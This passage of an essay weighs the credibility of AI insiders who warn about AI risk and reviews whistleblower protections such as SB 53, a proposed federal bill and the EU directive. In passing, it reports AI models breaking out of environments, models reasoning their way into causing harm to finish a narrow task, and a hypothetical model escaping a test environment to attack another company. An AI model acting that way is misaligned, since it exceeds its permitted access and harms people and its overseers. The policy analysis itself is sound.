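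People outside the network can also draw a different conclusion from the same events. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the recent break-ins by AI models were generally security incidents. He thinks better security may be a more attainable first step than solving alignment. His company sells security services, so he has a professional interest too.

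Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents has moved closer to Coxon's. In July, it described them more as operational failures than alignment failures. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two alignment problems: the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better isolation would have prevented the break-ins, as Dinaburg's view implies, but would not have fixed either problem.

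### Rival employers and shares in a competitor

Several critics of OpenAI have gone to work for Anthropic. Leike joined soon after resigning, and Markov worked there when he accused Altman of lying. Both would probably benefit if customers or recruits came to distrust OpenAI. Other critics run or work for organisations that depend on public concern about AI, including Kokotajlo's forecasting group and the non-profit Kim now leads.

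A researcher who thinks a company neglects safety will look for one that seems more careful, so taking a job at a rival is consistent with sincere concern as well as self-interest. Markov also took a legal risk, because people who file declarations in US federal courts normally do so under penalty of perjury. If Kokotajlo had only wanted attention, he would have had little reason to announce that events were moving at 65% of the pace he had predicted.

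Interests like these matter most when readers have to take someone's word for a claim. They are a reason to give Leike's view of OpenAI's culture less weight than the record of what happened to its safety teams, and to treat Markov's accusation as unproven.

Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, which gave him a financial reason to criticise Anthropic and spare OpenAI. But according to Gonzales, he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI.

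### Alarm as marketing

Fortune (2026) reports that AI companies have warned about the dangers of their own technology, and that sceptics think they do so to make their products seem all-powerful. Axios reports a related charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the largest companies. An employee's warning could have the same effect even if the employee didn't intend it.

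Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt, and he had left without any Anthropic shares that would gain value from one. He also claimed that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, which would mean they understate their concerns in public rather than exaggerate them for publicity. Axios reporters had a similar impression after months of conversations with dozens of insiders, who sounded increasingly worried. But readers can't check private conversations, and Axios conceded that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

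Hubinger and Marks are harder cases because they spoke two months before Anthropic's listing and, like most of its staff, probably held its stock. But it isn't obvious whether their statements would raise or lower the price. An investor who hears that a product might kill everyone could conclude that it is extremely powerful, or that governments are about to restrict it.

The charge that warnings are marketing is most plausible for broad claims about how powerful AI will become. It is much less plausible for the exit agreement, which embarrassed OpenAI, or for findings that a company's safety monitoring has got worse. It also doesn't fit AISI, which has no AI models to sell.

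### Insiders who disagree

Some prominent researchers have publicly rejected these warnings. In 2024, Goldman reported that Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered the threat to humanity overhyped. They argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work, was decades away. They also thought AI could help with climate change and future pandemics, and that a focus on extinction would lead to laws that held back innovation.

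LeCun, Ng and Li had interests of their own. LeCun's employer was building models that such laws would regulate, Ng ran a fund that invests in AI start-ups, and Li had co-founded an AI start-up. All three also risked their reputations as experts if AI advanced faster than they expected. But they faced little risk of retaliation for disagreeing with the warnings, since their position suited most of the industry. By the logic of costly signals, their disagreement is weaker evidence of sincerity than giving up shares.

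The sceptics' claim about timing looks less likely now than it once did. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. However, this progress doesn't prove that AI will be catastrophic, and the sceptics could still be right that the danger is exaggerated.

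Ng and Li were not working at frontier AI companies when they made these arguments, so they hadn't necessarily seen the same evidence as the dissenters. Disagreement among current staff is harder to observe. In November 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic 内部出现分歧* (郑, 2026) cited an Axios report that some people inside OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to keep unreleased models in-house or even pause their training. Colleagues who think this unnecessary have little reason to say so publicly while their company is still releasing models, so their silence doesn't show that they agree with the warnings.

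## Measures that make speaking up cheaper

If people had less to lose by speaking up, outsiders would hear from more of those who know something, and could learn more from the silence of the rest. Lawmakers, non-profits and employers can each reduce some of these potential losses. But a measure helps only people who keep quiet because they fear the loss it covers, so protection against dismissal does little for someone who mainly fears losing friends.

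### Protection against dismissal

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblowing Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Not law | Has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026 |
| Who can report a breach of the law | Any employee | Employees and contractors, current or former | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers |
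| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Employees who handle serious safety risks, and only for catastrophic dangers | The same people, if the company has not responded appropriately | Nobody |
| Does it protect people who go public? | No | No | In some urgent cases |

California already protected employees who reported illegal conduct, and SB 53, signed in September 2025, made more conduct by AI companies illegal. Companies that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must now publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can report a breach of that framework or a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. An engineer whose company skipped a safety test promised in its framework could therefore report that as a violation of the law.

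For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a danger that comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also escape human control, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or help someone make a weapon of mass destruction.

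Elena and Martin work on a safety team, so they would probably qualify. The definition may also include staff who protect models from theft, but courts may have to settle its limits. It leaves out contractors. A salesperson who learned of the same danger would have to find a breach of the law.

Under California's AI safety law, as published by FindLaw, a covered employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes the law more narrowly, as protecting people mainly after harm has occurred. The threshold for danger is still high, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count. That threshold is hard to apply for an engineer with one odd test result, who may have no idea how many people the model could kill.

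SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. It doesn't mention outside evaluators or the press, so it would not clearly have protected Korbak for anything he told METR, and it would not cover a public post like Coxon's.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a broader federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect people who report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. The bill would newly cover a contractor who reports that a model gave dangerous instructions, and an employee who warns about weak security, as Aschenbrenner says he did.

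The bill has not become law. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no progress since the bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. That September, Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* still described S. 1792 as an opportunity for Congress. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

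Koivula and Koch explain that the EU directive covers more kinds of worker than SB 53 does. The directive also protects the whistleblower's relatives. SB 53 does not, which the Institute for Law & AI considers a serious omission because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

The European Commission's AI Office has a confidential reporting tool. The office tells people within 14 working days whether it can handle their case and normally gives feedback within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since August 2026, it has also been able to demand documents, examine models and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers raise G, the good that an employee can expect a warning to do. A researcher in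 San Francisco could also use the tool, but EU law would probably not stop a Californian employer from dismissing them for it.

### Dangers that break no law

Current law might not protect an AI company employee who warns the government about a dangerous model. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical OpenAI employee who realised before July 2026 that a model could escape its test environment and attack another company. Federal employees have long been protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger", but that law doesn't cover private companies. New York, unlike most states, protects private-sector employees who report dangers to public health or safety.

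Lawyers can sometimes present a danger as a breach of the law. In a July 2024 complaint to the SEC, OpenAI staff argued that a company misleads its investors when it breaks its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that, by this logic, employees of a company that made no commitments would have no protection. SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to publish commitments.

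The federal bill could leave some of the gap open. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object to the bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond". A whistleblower would need to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and a company could defend itself by pointing to almost anything it had done. The bill reduces this problem by protecting people who reasonably believe that a violation has occurred, but courts would still have to decide what counts as an appropriate response.

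California's SB 53 could protect a safety researcher from being fired for raising a concern, but the researcher may still see little point in reporting it if no one is likely to act. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for raising a concern. Under SB 53, an employee only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The federal bill would use a similar rule.

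Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a presumption, modelled on a California law, that any penalty within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. Suppose companies dismiss 80 employees within 90 days of their reports, 60 for reporting and 20 for unrelated reasons. An outsider could not tell which dismissals were retaliation, but the presumption would make the companies justify all 80. It would also give employees who expect to lose their jobs a reason to file a report, as the unproductive employees did in the Hamburg experiment. Employers could avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91 to penalize someone.

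Employees without savings also need their retaliation claims decided quickly. Wilson and colleagues write that OSHA took nearly four years to investigate John Barnett's claim against Boeing. The federal bill would let employees go to court if the Labor Department had not decided their claim within 180 days.

SB 53 lets a judge grant temporary relief while a case continues. If a judge ordered the company to keep Elena in her job, she would keep her salary, her vesting schedule and her visa. This could help her more than compensation paid several years later.

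Fines give companies little reason to avoid retaliation. California's maximum is $10,000 per violation. Gitau and colleagues propose a federal penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or up to $200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for not providing punitive damages and predicts long, expensive lawsuits over the law's remedies. Punitive damages seemed to make the state laws in Johnson and colleagues' study more effective.

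There is no good evidence yet on whether SB 53 has led more people to raise safety concerns. Because the law defines protected employees narrowly, researchers could test this by comparing safety staff with colleagues it doesn't protect, using anonymous surveys from before and after it took effect in January 2026.

### Help with legal costs

Legal fees in retaliation cases commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Get help with your legal fees*. The upper figure is four times Elena's savings.

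LASST, which the litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024, runs a legal defence fund for people who speak up about AI safety. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *LASST*, current and former employees, contractors and other insiders can apply if their legal problem is in the United States. The fund can pay for a technical expert, a lawsuit over retaliation, the response to a subpoena or advice before a disclosure. LASST's own lawyers also give free, confidential advice. Early advice can also improve the warning itself, as when a lawyer's suggestion led Cheung to the regulator that stopped Theranos.

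Whistleblowers don't have to prove financial need, although journalists and relatives who support them do. This rule would help an employee who is rich on paper but can't yet sell any shares. It also avoids a delay while someone checks bank statements. But the fund could end up paying for someone like Martin, who has $5 million in cash and might have spoken up without its help. The Signals Network, another non-profit that supports whistleblowers, takes applicants' assets into account.

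LASST doesn't pay living costs, so a grant would cover Elena's lawyer but not her rent. It also prefers to pay bills after the applicant has incurred them, though it can pay in advance if necessary. The Signals Network and another non-profit, Psst, can help with living costs. All three choose their cases, so an employee can't be sure of help before asking. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked LASST's fund as inactive in April 2026, although the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) continued to list it.

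### Matching people who share a concern

After Joshua Dean, another Boeing whistleblower, died in 2024, ten more employees came forward. Wilson and colleagues write that Boeing's whistleblowers had each seen hazards but didn't know about one another, which made it easier for the company to dismiss their complaints one at a time.

Psst tries to solve this problem with a service called The Safe. An employee deposits a concern, and Psst can match it with a colleague's so that the two can disclose together. Two of the researchers who worked with Wilson are from Psst, so they have an interest in recommending collective disclosure.

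Matching could make a disclosure stronger evidence of a hazard. In the earlier example of a company with 100 employees, suppose each alarmed employee has a 10% chance of depositing a concern, and Psst acts only if it receives at least two. It would find a match 92% of the time if the hazard were real and 8% of the time if it weren't. A joint disclosure would therefore multiply the odds that the hazard is real by about 11, compared with 2.4 for learning only that at least one person had spoken. As before, this assumes that the employees reach their conclusions independently.

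If each witness had only a 1% chance of depositing a concern, Psst would find a match for 6% of real hazards. Without matching, the same 1% chance of reporting would produce at least one warning for 33% of them. People who would have spoken alone might also wait for a colleague who never comes forward. Matching therefore works best when a deposit feels much safer than a report. It would help people come forward if they fear being the only one, but it can't help the sole witness to a problem.

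Employees who doubt their own judgement can also use Third Opinion, an AIWI service that lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information.

### Shares and exit agreements

OpenAI dropped its threat to take away vested shares in 2024, and AIWI says that Anthropic also cancelled non-disparagement terms after the controversy. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but a company can still pay someone not to criticise it in public.

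The federal bill would make any waiver of its protections unenforceable. Gitau and colleagues want it to also ban companies from using agreements that staff could reasonably read as forbidding a protected report. An SEC rule already does something similar for reports about securities violations. The change would help people who wrongly believe their confidentiality agreement stops them from going to the government.

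It is less clear whether the bill would replace lost shares. An employee who wins their case would get their job back and twice the back pay they are owed, but courts have not settled whether back pay includes stock. Suppose a company dismisses Elena and has to take her back a year later. Twice her salary for that year would be $700,000. Another 20,000 shares worth $1.6 million would have vested, and including them would raise the payment to $3.9 million. Sayidali and colleagues want the law to name cancelling shares as a form of retaliation, and San Francisco Public Press notes that SB 53 doesn't mention it either.

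Companies could also let shares vest earlier. Under her one-year cliff, Elena gains $960,000 by waiting four months to speak. If her shares vested monthly from the start, she would already own 8,000 of them and would gain $320,000 by waiting. She would still lose most of her grant if dismissed, but she would have less reason to delay. Anthropic's shares already begin to vest after six months instead of the usual year, according to Coxon.

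Earlier or more frequent share sales would mainly help long-serving staff like Martin, who could build savings that don't depend on the company. These sales have to happen before the employee discovers a serious problem, because someone who knows about the problem and sells before raising it may be guilty of insider trading. A private company could also promise former employees the same access to tender offers as current ones, whatever they say about the company. Employers use vesting to keep staff, so they may resist such changes.

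### The right to stay in the country

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill specifically protects the visa of a whistleblower at an AI company. Gitau and colleagues propose adding such protection to the federal bill, modeled on the POWER Act, an earlier proposal for migrant workers. Withdrawing or failing to renew an employee's visa petition because of a protected report would then count as retaliation.

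An employee who made a credible case would also receive permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. The protection would not depend on winning. Elena would have to leave the country long before a typical investigation ended, so protection that began only after she won would be almost useless to her.

This measure would probably let more visa holders speak up than any other here, especially if the government abolishes the 60-day grace period. Some employees facing dismissal might file a weak complaint just to stay longer. To prevent this, the draft requires documents showing the disclosure and what the employer did next. The draft doesn't mention spouses or children, so a researcher with a family might still keep quiet.

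### A share of the penalty

US reward programmes typically pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money the government recovers. For example, if a report has a 20% chance of leading to a $100 million penalty and the whistleblower would receive 15%, the expected reward is $3 million. Reporting conduct that carries no legal penalty earns no reward.

The federal bill offers no reward. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Congress usually creates rewards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it hasn't done for AI. A reward paid as a share of state penalties would also be small compared with what employees could lose. SB 53 fines developers up to $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share of the maximum would be $300,000, less than a tenth of the value of Elena's grant.

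Employees of AI companies can already seek rewards for reporting that their company broke securities law. Anthropic's stock market listing makes this more relevant, because a public company makes more statements to investors that could prove misleading. A researcher might qualify with evidence that the company hid a known danger in its annual report, but not for thinking that an openly disclosed risk is too high.

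Gitau and colleagues suggest that faster vesting could work as an incentive when the government recovers nothing. Faster vesting would give the most protection to people with the largest unvested grants, but they would also have the most to gain from an unfounded complaint.

### Trade secrets, unfounded claims and internal channels

Early drafts of SB 53 protected all employees, contractors and board members, but legislators narrowed the coverage in early September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the law, told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies were worried about their trade secrets. He also thought that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly.

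Wilson and colleagues reply that an employee can often report a dangerous result without revealing how the model works. If secrets are needed as evidence, the employee can give them to the government in confidence. They also found few cases of whistleblowers harming a company by leaking its secrets. But federal trade secrets law protects such reports only if they concern a legal violation, so Wilson and colleagues want Congress to protect reports of serious dangers too.

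This reply doesn't work for public disclosures, because competitors can read them. Gitau and colleagues still want to protect these disclosures if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. A company could reasonably object that the employee would be the first to judge whether those conditions applied.

In the Hamburg experiment, the rule that best limited unfounded claims protected only confirmed reports. SB 53 and the federal bill also protect people who turn out to be wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. Larger rewards under the False Claims Act did not seem to attract worse claims. But nobody knows how many reports about AI would prove unfounded, and regulators would need technical experts to check them.

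Most whistleblowers seem to try their employer first, though executives also fear that staff will go straight to outsiders. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reports in *AI Companies* that three-quarters of the people who received SEC rewards in 2021 had raised their concerns internally first, but that figure leaves out everyone whose report did not earn a reward. AIWI also cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies, in which companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits and lower fines. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits or reduced fines, because well-run companies may encourage more reports.

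SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the whistleblower monthly updates and inform directors every quarter. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could still work out who made a report, particularly if few people can use the channel. Someone who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause may use the channel, but SB 53 does not protect them if the company identifies and punishes them.

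AI companies run their own reporting channels, and some employees don't trust them. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had attended training on how to report a concern. The FAA dealt with a similar problem by having NASA collect pilots' reports.
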